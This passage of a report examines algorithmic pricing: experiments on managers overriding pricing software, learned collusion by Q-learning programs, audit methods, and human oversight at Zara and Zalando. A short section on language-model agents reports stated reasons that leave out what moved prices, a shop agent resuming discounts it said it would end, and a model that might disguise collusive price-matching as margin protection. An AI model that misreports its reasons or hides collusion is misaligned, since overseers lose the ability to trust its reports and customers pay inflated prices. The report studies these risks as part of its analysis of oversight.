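Overrides lowered prices whether players charged less or more than the program recommended. Players accepted a recommendation of 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game, and those who rejected it charged 2.21 less on average. Rejections triggered a punishment, in which the program recommended 1. Between 32% and 43% of players then charged more than 1, often because they wanted the price to recover. But the program recommended 4 again only after both sellers had charged the same price, either 1 or 4, so if one player entered 4 while the other accepted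 1, it recommended 1 again. Punishment lasted 1.7 rounds on average when both sellers used the program and 3.1 when only one did, and in one case it lasted 39 rounds. After the first punishment in a game ended, players ignored the recommendation to return to 4 about 63% of the time.

The manager in the running example restored a high price because the rival's program copied her. In this experiment, a lone attempt to raise the price kept the punishment going.

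These results probably overstate how much overrides would lower prices in a real market. Players saw every recommendation and could change it at no cost, without having to justify the change to a superior. The hotel managers whom Garcia and colleagues studied changed a price about once in 35 days. The experiment also had only two firms, their products were identical, and the program never adapted. A program trained against people who often override it might learn to wait longer before punishing, or to follow a rival who raises the price. The benchmark was two people playing without a program, who learned to keep prices high, so the program's recommendations disrupted collusion that was already developing. They would have less to disrupt in a market where managers compete hard.

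However, the players' impatience with the program is not unusual. Normann and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people also undercut too often, even though they knew that the program would never cooperate again once they did.

### Markets with some programs and some people

The experiment used the program from Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025). Werner assigned it to some sellers instead of letting them choose. Markets where only some sellers use pricing algorithms are common. Werner cites a 2016 study that found only about a third of sellers of Amazon's most popular products used one.

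Werner's experiment ran online in 2021 with 313 participants, in the same kind of market but with two or three sellers. Participants knew which rivals used a program but not the program's strategy. The table gives average market prices over three games. The figures for markets without people come from 1,000 simulations in which new programs learned with the same settings.

| Number of sellers | People only | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
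|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, one program made no clear difference to prices, but two raised them. With three sellers, one program seems to have lowered prices, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.07). Two programs raised prices again. People's prices also caught up with the programs' as people gained experience. By the last game, three people without a program charged 2.40 on average, about the same as in the simulated markets with three programs.

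The simulated figure for three programs may be too low as a guide to real markets, because it averages over everything the programs learned, while a firm would pick a program that had done well in testing. Three copies of the program that Werner selected would keep charging a price of 4 until one deviated.

The price is lowest with one program and two people because of how the program punishes price cuts. After anyone cuts the price, both people have to charge 1 in the same round as the program, and then both have to charge 4 in the next round. They cannot talk to each other, and most pairs never managed to do this.

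Undercutting the program is also more profitable, relative to cooperating, with three sellers than with two. Three sellers who all charge 4 earn 80 each. If a person facing two copies of the program alternates between undercutting at 3 and accepting punishment at 1, they earn 180 and then 20, or 100 on average. With two sellers, the same cycle earns less than cooperation. Werner estimated that 61% of people facing one program always cooperated by the last game, compared with 48% of those facing two. In both markets, about 29% used the undercutting cycle.

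Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the opposite when one of the three sellers was a program. In their experiment, markets with one program and two people had significantly higher prices than markets with three people. Sellers could choose only a high or a low price. If all three chose the high price, each earned 800. A seller who alone chose the low price earned 1,440, two who chose it earned 720 each, and three earned 480 each. The program started with the high price. In each later round, its probability of choosing the high price equaled the share of rivals who had chosen that price in the previous round.

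The two programs respond very differently when only one of the people charges a high price.

| What the two people last charged | Normann and Sternberg's program | Werner's program |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High if it also charged high, otherwise low |
| One high, one low | High half the time | Low |
| Both low | Low | High if it also charged low, otherwise low |

When a person tries to raise the price in Normann and Sternberg's market, there is an even chance that the program will raise its price too, and the other person may then follow. In Werner's market, the same attempt gets no response. Werner attributes his result to how people played against his program and notes that Normann and Sternberg's market was simpler. Their market had only two prices, so the sellers also had less to coordinate on.

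The firm that used the program in Normann and Sternberg's experiment earned significantly less than its rivals. This may be because the program never undercuts first, and after one rival has cut the price, it still charges the high price half the time and sells nothing if that rival stays low. A firm would therefore prefer that a competitor adopt such a program. Telling participants that a program was in the market did not significantly change prices, so only requiring firms to disclose their use of pricing software might not change how their rivals price.

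### One manual seller among many programs

Laboratory markets have two or three sellers, so they provide little evidence about larger markets. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied larger markets mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. In their model, N sellers with no costs offer the same product, and the cheapest takes every sale. The highest possible price is 1, and the competitive price is close to 0. The pricing programs' strategies are in equilibrium, meaning that no seller could earn noticeably more by switching strategies while the others kept theirs. These strategies can keep the price at 1 by threatening to punish any seller that undercuts it.

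One seller then stops using its program and sets prices by hand. Collina and colleagues assume that this seller earns, over time, about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices that rivals actually charged. The other programs keep their strategies. If they charge 1 until anyone charges less, and 0 from then on, the manual seller soon tries a slightly lower price and the market price falls to 0.

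Milder threats leave a higher price, but the average market price is still at most (1 + ln N)/N. The sellers' combined profit is at most 1 per round, so the seller with the lowest profit earns at most 1/N. Because the programs' strategies are in equilibrium, that seller cannot earn more than 1/N by switching to manual pricing. For any price p, a manual seller who does as well as the best single price earns at least p times the share of rounds in which every rival charges more than p. That share is therefore at most 1/(N × p), and adding up these limits over all prices from 0 to 1 gives the bound on the average price.

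| Number of sellers | Highest average price after one seller switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

Collina and colleagues construct strategies that reach this limit, so a single manual seller doesn't guarantee a lower price than the table shows. If the seller who switches has a middling profit instead of the lowest, the limit is higher, but by less than a factor of two. Several manual sellers have a stronger effect. With M manual sellers, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), regardless of how many programs there are or what strategies they use. This limit is 0.74 for two manual sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

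The effect fails in some markets. With two sellers, the price can stay at 85% of its maximum. It can also stay high in a larger market if the most profitable seller is the one who switches to pricing by hand. The programs may have settled on an arrangement where one seller charges just under 1 and makes every sale, while the others charge 1 because they threaten one another. If the favoured seller starts pricing by hand, it keeps charging just under 1. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may learn more from checking the pricing of low-profit sellers than from focusing on the most profitable ones.

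The result also depends on the programs not reacting when a seller switches to manual pricing. In the basic model, they have to keep that seller's profits low, since otherwise it would have switched already, and this holds prices down. Programs that can recognise a manual seller and agree on new strategies can let it do well and still keep the price close to 1, however many sellers there are. Collina and colleagues think this may become more likely as AI agents get better at adjusting their long-run strategies.

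The assumption about people is harder to defend. A person who always charges 4 alongside Werner's program earns 120 a round, but charging 3 would have earned 180 against the same prices from the program. Someone who behaved as the theory assumes would undercut the program, but most people in Werner's two-seller markets did not, because they understood that it would retaliate. Real managers may be similarly cautious, in which case one manual seller would lower prices less than the theory predicts.

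### When overriding is costly

The manual seller in this theory gives up the program completely, whereas most managers keep it and occasionally change a price. Matthew Leisten's *Algorithmic Competition, with Humans*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, contains one of the few models that include managers' oversight of pricing programs, according to Normann and colleagues. As Collina and colleagues describe the model, the programs set prices in response to rivals' prices, and the game is played only once. Because there are no later rounds in which to retaliate, high prices have to come from commitment to a rule, as in Brown and MacKay's work on fast pricing.

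The running example can be adapted to illustrate a game of this kind, though it is not a version of Leisten's own results. Seller 1 sets a price for the week, and seller 2's program matches it. Seller 2's manager can then replace the matched price, but doing so has a cost, such as the time spent writing a justification or arguing with a superior. If seller 1 charges p, an override earns seller 2 an extra 1.125 × (p − 4)². The manager keeps the matched price as long as this gain is no larger than the cost, and seller 1 chooses its price accordingly.

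| Cost of an override | Prices (1 and 2) | Profits before override costs (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 and 4.07 | 32.14 and 33.15 |
| 0.50 | 4.67 and 4.67 | 34.22 and 34.22 |
| 1.13 | 5 and 5 | 35 and 35 |
| 4.50 or more | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 |

A small cost of overriding the program is enough to raise prices, and in equilibrium the manager never overrides it. An outsider who saw no overrides might conclude that the program's prices were good. Both sellers also earn more when overriding is difficult, so a firm may choose to make it difficult for its own staff without any pressure from a vendor. RealPage allegedly required managers to give written reasons for overrides and face review by an advisor, which would also make overriding harder.

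### The gap in field evidence

Keeping managers in control is most likely to lower prices where programs would otherwise hold them near the joint-profit price, and where managers can override easily and have a reason to undercut, such as a target for units sold. It does little for customers if managers rarely override, or if they are patient enough to keep prices high themselves, as the laboratory players without a program learned to do. It can raise prices where programs tend to undercut each other down to the floor and a manager resets prices to a higher level. A firm can prevent this by allowing only overrides that lower a price, as Zalando did.

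Very few studies have tested how human overrides affect competition in a real market. Huelden and colleagues measured what blocking overrides did to Zalando's own sales and profit, but not how competitors responded. The hotel estimates by Garcia and colleagues don't cover rivals that share a program. Werner notes that his two-seller results resemble those of the German petrol study by Assad and co-authors. But Assad and co-authors could not observe which programs the stations used, and nobody has reported how often station managers overrode them. Werner also cites a study of the Dutch online marketplace Bol by Hanspach and co-authors, in which the outcome varied with the exact number of algorithms in the market.

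A good test would need recommended prices, final prices and the reasons for overrides from competing firms in the same local market. A shared vendor may already hold most of this data. It could make overriding easier in randomly chosen towns and compare town-wide prices there with those in other towns, including the prices of firms that don't use its software. The RealPage decree is a less useful test because it makes refusing a recommendation easier but also changes the rules on competitors' data, auto-accept and price floors. If rents fall afterwards, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall came from managers' greater freedom to refuse recommendations.

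## Learned pricing models that people cannot read

The people in Werner's experiment had to play against a pricing program to find out its strategy. A firm's staff can be in the same position if their program has learned its own reaction rule, because they may not know what it will do when a competitor cuts a price.

### Three sources of opacity

A pricing model is opaque when people cannot tell from it why it sets a price or what it would do in other circumstances. Opacity has three sources, which hide different settings.

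| Source | What people lack | What it hides most |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Access to code or data that someone else holds | The goal, the limits and the origin of the data |
| Complexity | A way to follow the calculation, even with full access | How much weight each kind of data carries |
| Untested situations | Evidence of what the model does in circumstances it has not met | The reaction to competitors, and behaviour near the price limits |

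Secrecy about how pricing software works is a problem for competitors, regulators and firms that rent the software from a vendor. Access to the software removes the secrecy, which is why the RealPage decree lets the government inspect code, but the model may still be too complex to understand. A neural network may calculate a price from hundreds of inputs and millions of parameters, and its owner can read them all without learning whether a competitor's price has much effect on the result.

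Even a small, fully public model can surprise its owner in a situation it has not encountered. Hartline points out that inspecting the source code of a program that has learned to keep prices high would not reveal any intent to collude. The code contains instructions for learning, and the program develops its strategy later.

### Calvano and colleagues' experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how such a strategy can develop in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two sellers with the demand formula that the language-model experiments later borrowed. Under this formula, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. In each round, two Q-learning programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices each, between 1.43 and 1.97, without communicating.

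Each program's only input was the two prices from the previous round, which made 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table with a value for every price in every situation, or 3,375 values. After each round it updated one of them, moving it towards that round's profit plus 0.95 times the highest value in the situation that followed. Including that later value allows a program to learn about retaliation, because a price cut that earns a lot now but leads to a situation in which the rival charges less ends up with a low value.

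The programs began with random prices and experimented less and less. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, a program still chose half of its prices at random after about 173,000 rounds. A run ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds in a row.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale from 0% at the competitive price to 100% at the price that maximizes joint profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, with 1,000 runs each, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the runs the researchers examined most closely, the two programs settled on the same constant price only 28% of the time. In the other runs, the programs settled on different prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices.

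High prices could have come from poor learning, so the researchers looked for signs of strategy. The gain fell to 16% when they lowered the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, and it was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices. Rounding to 15 prices can alone produce a gain of up to about 12%. The programs therefore came close to competing when retaliation was impossible or would not have mattered to them.

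Calvano and colleagues then took two programs that had finished learning, made one undercut the other for a single round, and let both continue as they had learned. The rival cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both prices climbed back to where they had been. The researchers concluded that the programs had taught themselves to punish price cuts and then to forgive them. Nobody had written that rule, and the people who set the goal and the range could not have found it in either setting.

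### Long training, identical programs and simple markets

The training time is hard to reconcile with real markets. With learning settings at the middle of the grid the researchers tested, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues had chosen slow learners to show that collusion was possible, and suggested that better methods might be faster.

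*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested that suggestion in the same market with soft actor-critic, a more modern method. It uses one neural network to estimate how much profit a price will bring and another to choose the price. Each result also adjusts the estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates one value at a time. Some pairs reached stable high prices within about 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly pricing. That is still slower than the rise in margins at German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which Frick says took a couple of years. In 36% of the cases Frick tested, the rival's reaction made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

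A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation before release, but the simulated rival will not be the real one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market of Calvano and colleagues, switched off learning, and then matched programs from different pairs. The average price fell from 1.78 to 1.53. When Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test with learning left on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and recovered only partly over tens of thousands of further rounds.

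Programs trained separately are therefore unlikely to collude when they first compete, even if they use the same method. A shared vendor could undo this protection by training its programs against one another and then selling them to competing firms, because programs that had trained together would then compete in the market.

Collusion is even harder when sellers use different learning methods. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of this research, describes an experiment that paired Q-learning with a faster version that uses a neural network. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. Bichler and colleagues found competitive prices in most pairings of standard learning methods. Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers different costs and demand and still found high prices, but both sellers always used Q-learning.

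The market was also simple, with two sellers, 15 prices and steady demand. When Calvano and colleagues added a third and a fourth seller, and random changes in demand, collusion weakened but remained substantial. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the average price fell from 1.76 with 15 possible prices to 1.58 with 200, because the programs had many more situations to learn about. Frick's programs could charge any price in a range, so this weakness is specific to learning by table and may not protect customers from newer methods.

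Wu and Zeevi studied sellers who have to estimate demand from noisy sales. A seller that includes competitors' prices in its estimates earns more than one that ignores them, whatever the others do. When all sellers include them, prices converge to the competitive level. High prices that result from ignoring competitors are therefore less worrying, since sellers have a reason to start including competitors' prices. The result is no evidence against learned retaliation, because the programs in this model maximise only the next round's revenue, which gives them no incentive to punish competitors.

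### What a forced price cut can prove

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut with their own pairs and found the same pattern. After one program undercut the other for a round, the rival's price fell by an average of 0.30 from 1.78, and both prices were back to their earlier levels after about five rounds. In 92% of the pairs, the program that made the cut lost more than it gained.

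They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the joint-profit level for a round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by lowering its price, to about 1.51 on average, before both prices returned to their earlier levels. A cartel member would have no reason to punish a rival for charging more.

There were only 225 situations, so every starting point could also be checked. In nine pairs out of ten, all 225 led to the same resting price or cycle, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. With tables of random numbers, prices still returned 70% of the time, though more slowly.

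The researchers also calculated the most profitable plan against each rival, allowing for all the rival's reactions. The average program could have earned 17.5% more with that plan than with its learned strategy, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs had nothing to gain. The programs never found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. When five more pairs trained until they met the stopping rule of Calvano and colleagues, the average possible gain was still 10.4%.

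This seems to conflict with the original finding that both programs were already responding as well as possible to each other in about half the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the type of deviation, because they read the earlier check as covering a single price change followed by a return to the old strategy, while their own plans can keep deviating. Frick's 36% also refers to one-round cuts, so longer plans might be profitable against some of those programs too.

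Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but which one is true matters to the firm. If no deviation would raise profit, an owner who cares only about profit has no reason to intervene. If a more profitable plan exists and the program has stopped searching, the owner can find it by testing plans in a simulation, and may then start to compete again.

### Checks that need no reading of the model

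A firm can run the forced price cut on a model of any complexity. It copies the trained model, switches off learning in the copy, and lets the copy set prices in a simulated market until prices settle. It then cuts the simulated rival's price for one round, restores it, and records how the copy responds. The results need careful reading, because competitive programs also respond to price cuts. In the running example, suppose the rival charges 6, cuts to 4.50 for one round and then returns to 6. Each program below reacts to the rival's last price.

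| Reaction rule | Price before the cut | One round after the cut | Two rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the rival's last price | 4.50 | 4.13 | 4.50 |
| Match the rival's last price | 6 | 4.50 | 6 |
| Punish any cut with three rounds at 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

A fall in the model's price is weak evidence of punishment by itself. The model is more likely to be punishing a rival if it prices below its best reply and stays there after the rival has restored its price. The firm should repeat the test with longer cuts and with price rises, because a model that lowers its price whether the rival cuts or raises its own may only be returning to its usual pattern.

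The test needs a working copy of the model, an estimate of demand and a stand-in for the rival, and the stand-in is the least reliable of the three. The programs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso charged about 1.54 on average, close to the competitive price, against nine scripted rivals, but 1.78 against the partners they had trained with. A firm that used the wrong stand-in would wrongly conclude that its model prices competitively.

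Staff can test the model without simulating a market by replaying past data. They feed it what the firm knew on each past day, such as stock, costs and competitors' prices, and record the price it proposes. They can then see how often it would have hit a limit and where its prices differ from those the firm charged. They can also change one input at a time, such as lowering every competitor's price by 10%, to trace the model's reaction rule over the situations in the log. The log has to contain the figures as they stood on the day, because later corrections would give the model information it could not have had.

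Past data give little direct evidence of how much profit a new model would earn. If the firm's old prices were spread evenly over 15 levels, the new model's price will match the old one in about one round in 15, so 3,000 past rounds provide about 200 usable ones. Past data also don't show how competitors would have reacted to a different price. Against a past rival price of 6, a proposal of 4.50 appears to earn 40.50, but it would earn only 33.75 if the rival matched it. The data also contain no examples of price wars or shortages that haven't happened.

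In a shadow run, the model receives live data and proposes prices, but the firm doesn't publish them and goes on pricing as before. This tests the data feeds and the limits under current conditions, and shows staff where they disagree with the model before a disagreement costs the firm money. The run requires a live connection and enough time to include unusual days, since two weeks in March won't show how the model prices in December.

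A shadow run cannot reveal a feedback loop, because customers and competitors never see the proposed prices. The program behind the $23 million book would have proposed a steady markup of 27% in a shadow run, because the other seller's program would never have responded to its price. A firm therefore still needs a small live trial afterward, with tight limits on how far prices can move.

### Auditing price records

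A regulator rarely has a copy of the model, but it may be able to obtain records of prices and sales. Hartline, Long and Zhang developed a test that uses these records to check whether a seller was responding competitively to its own profit. The test measures the seller's regret, which is the extra profit it would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another in every round in which it charged that price, with rivals' prices unchanged.

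The auditor starts with the prices, the units sold and the probability with which the program chose each price. Occasional experiments show what other prices would have earned, and the auditor gives rarer experiments more weight to compensate. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the best replacement price and adds up the missed profit, called regret. A seller passes if its regret is below a tolerated level and fails if it is more than twice that level.

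The seller's costs are usually unknown, so the auditor repeats the calculation with different costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. This protects innocent sellers, but it can greatly understate a seller's regret. Suppose the two sellers in the running example, who have no costs, both charge 6 in half the rounds and 5 in the other half.

| Assumed cost per unit | Regret at a price of 6 | Regret at a price of 5 | Average |
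|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true cost) | 4.50 | 1.13 | 2.81 |
| 1.50 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

The auditor would record a regret of 0.28, a tenth of the true figure. If the sellers always charged 6, a cost of 3 would explain their prices perfectly and the recorded regret would be zero. If independent evidence such as invoices showed that the cost was at most 0.50, the auditor would record 1.81, which is much closer to the true figure.

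The test also needs a lot of data. The number of rounds required grows with the square of the number of possible prices and the inverse square of how often the program tries each one. If a program spreads a fixed share of experiments evenly over its prices, doubling the number of prices multiplies the required rounds by about 16. Halving the tolerated regret multiplies them by four. The first version of the test assumes that the program never stops experimenting, so it does not apply to the programs of Calvano and colleagues once they have settled. Hartline reports that a 2025 version relaxes this assumption.

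A failed test does not prove collusion. The slow seller whose rival always matches it earns the most by charging 6. It fails when judged at its true cost, because the test counts the 40.50 it would have earned at 4.50 with the rival still at 6. Hartline accepts this. In his sense, a seller is not competing if it commits to a high price in the hope that others follow, or if it charges too much out of ignorance, but it need not be colluding in either case. A pass covers only one seller's conduct and does not show that the market price is competitive.

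### Reasons that language models give

Language-model agents write out reasons for their prices, but those reasons can leave out what actually moved a price. The reasons do have some connection to the prices, since Fish and colleagues could move an agent's next price slightly by changing its notes. But a person reading the DeepSeek agents' plans would have found no clear sign of the hidden profit penalty that had lowered their prices.

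A model's stated intentions are also unreliable. Anthropic's shop agent said it would end its discounts, then resumed them within days. A model trained not to talk about collusion might also keep matching a rival's price and describe this as protecting its margin.

Staff can test an agent's stated reason for a price by changing the fact it mentions. If the agent says it charged 6 because its competitor did, they can rerun the round with the competitor at 5. If the price stays at 6, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. They can also change a fact the agent did not mention and see whether the price moves. Each version needs many runs because a language model's answers vary, and the tests cover only the facts that staff think to change. Without such tests, the agent's notes are better used to decide what to investigate than to explain its prices.

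### Models that people can read

A firm can also choose a model whose rules people can follow, such as a short table of prices or a formula with a few terms. A small model is not always readable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso printed the strategy each program had learned, a table of 225 prices, and it looked like noise. They also wrote a rule by hand that fits the same table. It charges a high price unless the rival's last price was below a threshold, and it forms clean bands when printed. This rule punishes price cuts, so a readable model can still be harmful, but a manager who reads it can see the threat and remove it.

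Using a simple table can lower profit only slightly. Suppose the best price in the running example varies evenly between 3 and 5 with the weather, and a perfect model follows it exactly.

| Prices in the table | Profit lost compared with the perfect model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

Each doubling of the table cuts the loss to a quarter, so a finer table adds little. This advantage disappears when many facts matter at once, because a full table for ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 rows, and few people would read it. Demand models such as PepsiCo's are partly readable, because analysts can check each estimated elasticity even if they can't follow the search that turns the estimates into prices.

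Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, describe how managers at the fashion chain Zara used to set prices in end-of-season clearance sales. They marked a product down if its stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of selling, or if they wanted to merge two price groups to save work. In a 2008 trial in two countries, Zara used a program that forecast demand and searched for the prices with the highest revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8%.

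That figure probably overstates how much revenue is lost by using a readable rule. The old rule was designed to clear stock rather than to raise revenue, and a readable rule designed for revenue might have recovered some of the difference. The straight-line demand model in Chen and colleagues' example, which is about as readable as a model can be, lost roughly 5% of profit because it had the wrong shape.

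Some firms keep the complex model and fit a readable rule to its output, but the rule can leave out behavior that people need to know about. Suppose a program charges 6 but drops to 4 for one round after a rival cuts its price, and a log of 100 rounds contains one such cut. The rule "always charge 6" matches 99 of the 100 prices but leaves out how the program punishes the rival. People therefore have to test the rule with the same forced price cuts they use to test the original program.

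### Acceptance at Zara

Zara's program recommended prices, and country managers made the final decision. The company expected them to follow the recommendations, since their pay depended on revenue and the trial had gone well. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the winter sale of 2010, when managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the program but could overrule it. Franchise holders could ignore it.

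| Manager's decision | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often marked a product down when the program recommended leaving its price alone. The more weeks a product's stock would last, the more likely they were to reject the recommendation, which suggests that they were still trying to clear the shelves. With each additional price group they had to price, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate from the recommendations, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely.

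From summer 2011, Zara's screen showed managers their clearance revenue as a share of what the opening stock would have brought in at regular prices. This had no clear effect on acceptance. From summer 2012, it also showed the same figure for the previous year's sale, so that managers could tell whether a value such as 55 was good. Acceptance in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points more than in countries with Zara's own stores.

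Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison. The researchers used Zara's own-store countries as the comparison group because managers there had helped to design the screens, while franchise managers had not. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had accepted least before, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had accepted most. Part of that pattern could be chance, since groups chosen for very low or high figures tend to move back towards the average. Revenue had also improved by the winter sale of 2013, but collections and customers had changed in the three years between the two sales.

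Neither change explained how the program had arrived at a price, so managers accepted more of its recommendations without understanding it any better. This may well have been good for Zara's revenue, because the program had done better than the old rule in the trial. But higher acceptance does not itself show that the recommendations were good, since managers could also have accepted more of them if the program had been wrong.

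Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are bad. One manager rejects the 10 bad ones, and another rejects 10 good ones and accepts all the bad ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, and a third manager who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%. The franchise managers who accepted more when they had more prices to set may have been moving towards approving recommendations unread, since a longer list leaves less time for each price. A firm that rewards its staff for high acceptance encourages the same habit, and loses the rejections that might have helped it notice that its model was failing.

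## Tests of meaningful human oversight in practice and in law

Human oversight changes prices only if a person can notice a bad price and act on it. That person needs information about the price and the market, time to review them, authority to change the price, and a reason to disagree when it is wrong. A manager who approves every recommendation unread has the authority to override but never uses it. Firms can place a reviewer at five points around a pricing system, and which condition tends to be missing depends on the point.

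| Level of oversight | What the person does | Condition most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each price | Accepts or changes every recommendation | Time |
| Reviewing exceptions | Looks only at prices that a rule flags | Information about why the model chose the price |
| Setting limits and rules | Chooses the goal, price range and reaction rule | Information about how competitors will respond |
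| Auditing afterwards | Checks records of past prices | Authority to change the settings |
| Stopping the system | Halts it and restores fallback prices | A reason to act |

The people who set limits make perhaps a few dozen decisions a year and can spend hours on each, but they may still lack a reason to disagree with the software. A revenue manager whose bonus depends on revenue growth gains from raising a ceiling and has little to gain from lowering one. Auditors also have time, but if they can only send a report to the pricing team, that team decides whether anything changes.

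Stopping a pricing program is hard even with a button for it, because the employee who does so will have to explain the lost sales, and nobody will see the damage that the stop prevented. A trigger written down in advance helps. If the firm has decided that the program stops whenever more than 5% of prices are at their floor, the employee on duty can follow that rule and doesn't have to defend a hunch.

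### Forty-five people reading prices

The larger Zalando experiment covered about 650,000 products. Checking one price per product each week, at ten seconds a price, would take about 1,806 hours, or 45 people working 40 hours each. Zalando's prices differ by country, so checking all eight countries in the experiment would take 361 people.

In ten seconds, a reviewer can notice a winter coat priced at €1 but cannot look up its stock, last month's sales and a competitor's price. The reviewer therefore mostly checks whether the price looks familiar.

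Suppose one price in 200 is wrong. In a week a reviewer sees 14,400 prices, of which 72 are wrong. If she catches half of those and rejects 1% of the correct ones, she rejects 36 wrong prices and 143 correct ones. Four out of five of her rejections are mistakes, and a superior who looks into them will probably tell her to reject fewer prices. She may reach the same conclusion herself, since approving everything would make her right 99.5% of the time. Approval becomes routine at this scale even if the staff are conscientious.

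The checks are also expensive. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs €30, each check costs about 8 cents, and she finds one wrong price in every 400 checks. Reviewing pays only if a wrong price that slips through costs the firm more than about €33, or more still if she also rejects good prices. A wrong apartment rent fixed for a year easily costs that much, and so does a wrong PepsiCo price that stays on the shelf for six months. A wrong T-shirt price that the program will change next week probably doesn't.

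### What exception rules and samples catch

An exception rule flags the prices most likely to be wrong, which might include large changes, prices at a limit, prices for products with no sales history, and prices far from what a simple rule of thumb would give. Suppose the rule flags 2% of prices and these include 60% of the wrong ones. About one flagged price in seven is then wrong, which is often enough to keep a reviewer alert, and she can spend two minutes on each. If the extra time lets her catch 90% of the errors among the prices she reviews, a quarter of the staff find more errors than before.

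| Method | Prices checked per week | People needed | Wrong prices found, out of 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every price, ten seconds each | 650,000 | 45 | 1,625 |
| Flagged prices, two minutes each | 13,000 | 11 | 1,755 |
| Random sample, two minutes each | 600 | 0.5 | About 3 |

An alarm rule works only for errors that somebody anticipated. If a program raises every price by 0.5% a week, no single change will trigger an alarm set at 5%, but after a year prices will be about 30% higher. A competitor's program that follows each rise would make the new prices look normal.

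A random sample covers this gap because it does not depend on anyone's idea of what a bad price looks like. It catches very few individual errors but shows how common they are. If one price in 200 is wrong, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong price. If a fault affects only 50 products, the chance is under 5%. Samples are therefore better for finding mild faults that affect many products, while rare faults that produce extreme prices are better caught by exception rules.

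### What a low override rate means

Like a high acceptance rate, a low override rate can't by itself separate a good program from inattentive managers. It depends on the share of recommendations that are wrong (e), the share of wrong ones the manager rejects (c), and the share of good ones she rejects (f):

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different combinations give the same result.

| | Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong prices published per 1,000 |
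|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good program, careful manager | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 1 |
| Poor program, inattentive manager | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 90 |

To tell these apart, a firm has to measure c. It can plant wrong prices in the review queue, blocked from reaching customers, and measure the share the manager rejects. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. To estimate f, the firm can plant prices that a second person has checked and found good, and measure the share the manager rejects. It can then calculate the share of recommendations that are wrong as (override rate − f) / (c − f). For the inattentive manager that gives 10%, far more than her override rate suggests.

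Errors planted to test a manager's oversight have to resemble real ones. Anyone will notice a coat priced at one penny, so a test made up of such errors would overstate how well the manager catches mistakes. A rent set without accounting for a building site next door is a fairer test.

Other evidence is easier to collect. A log of 300 approvals in a minute is enough to show, without any experiment, that the review was not meaningful. The firm can also ask a manager to price 50 products without seeing the program's recommendations and then compare the two sets of prices, since people who have already seen the program's price tend to stay near it. If the program once ran for a week on faulty data, the firm can check whether overrides rose that week. Blocking overrides at random, as Zalando did, measures the value of the managers' changes but does not reveal the bad prices they let through.

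### Decisions taken solely by machine

European law has had to define real human involvement because some legal rights depend on it. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

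The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add an employee who clicks "approve". The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines they finalised in 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements don't include having time to review the decision or a reason to disagree with it.

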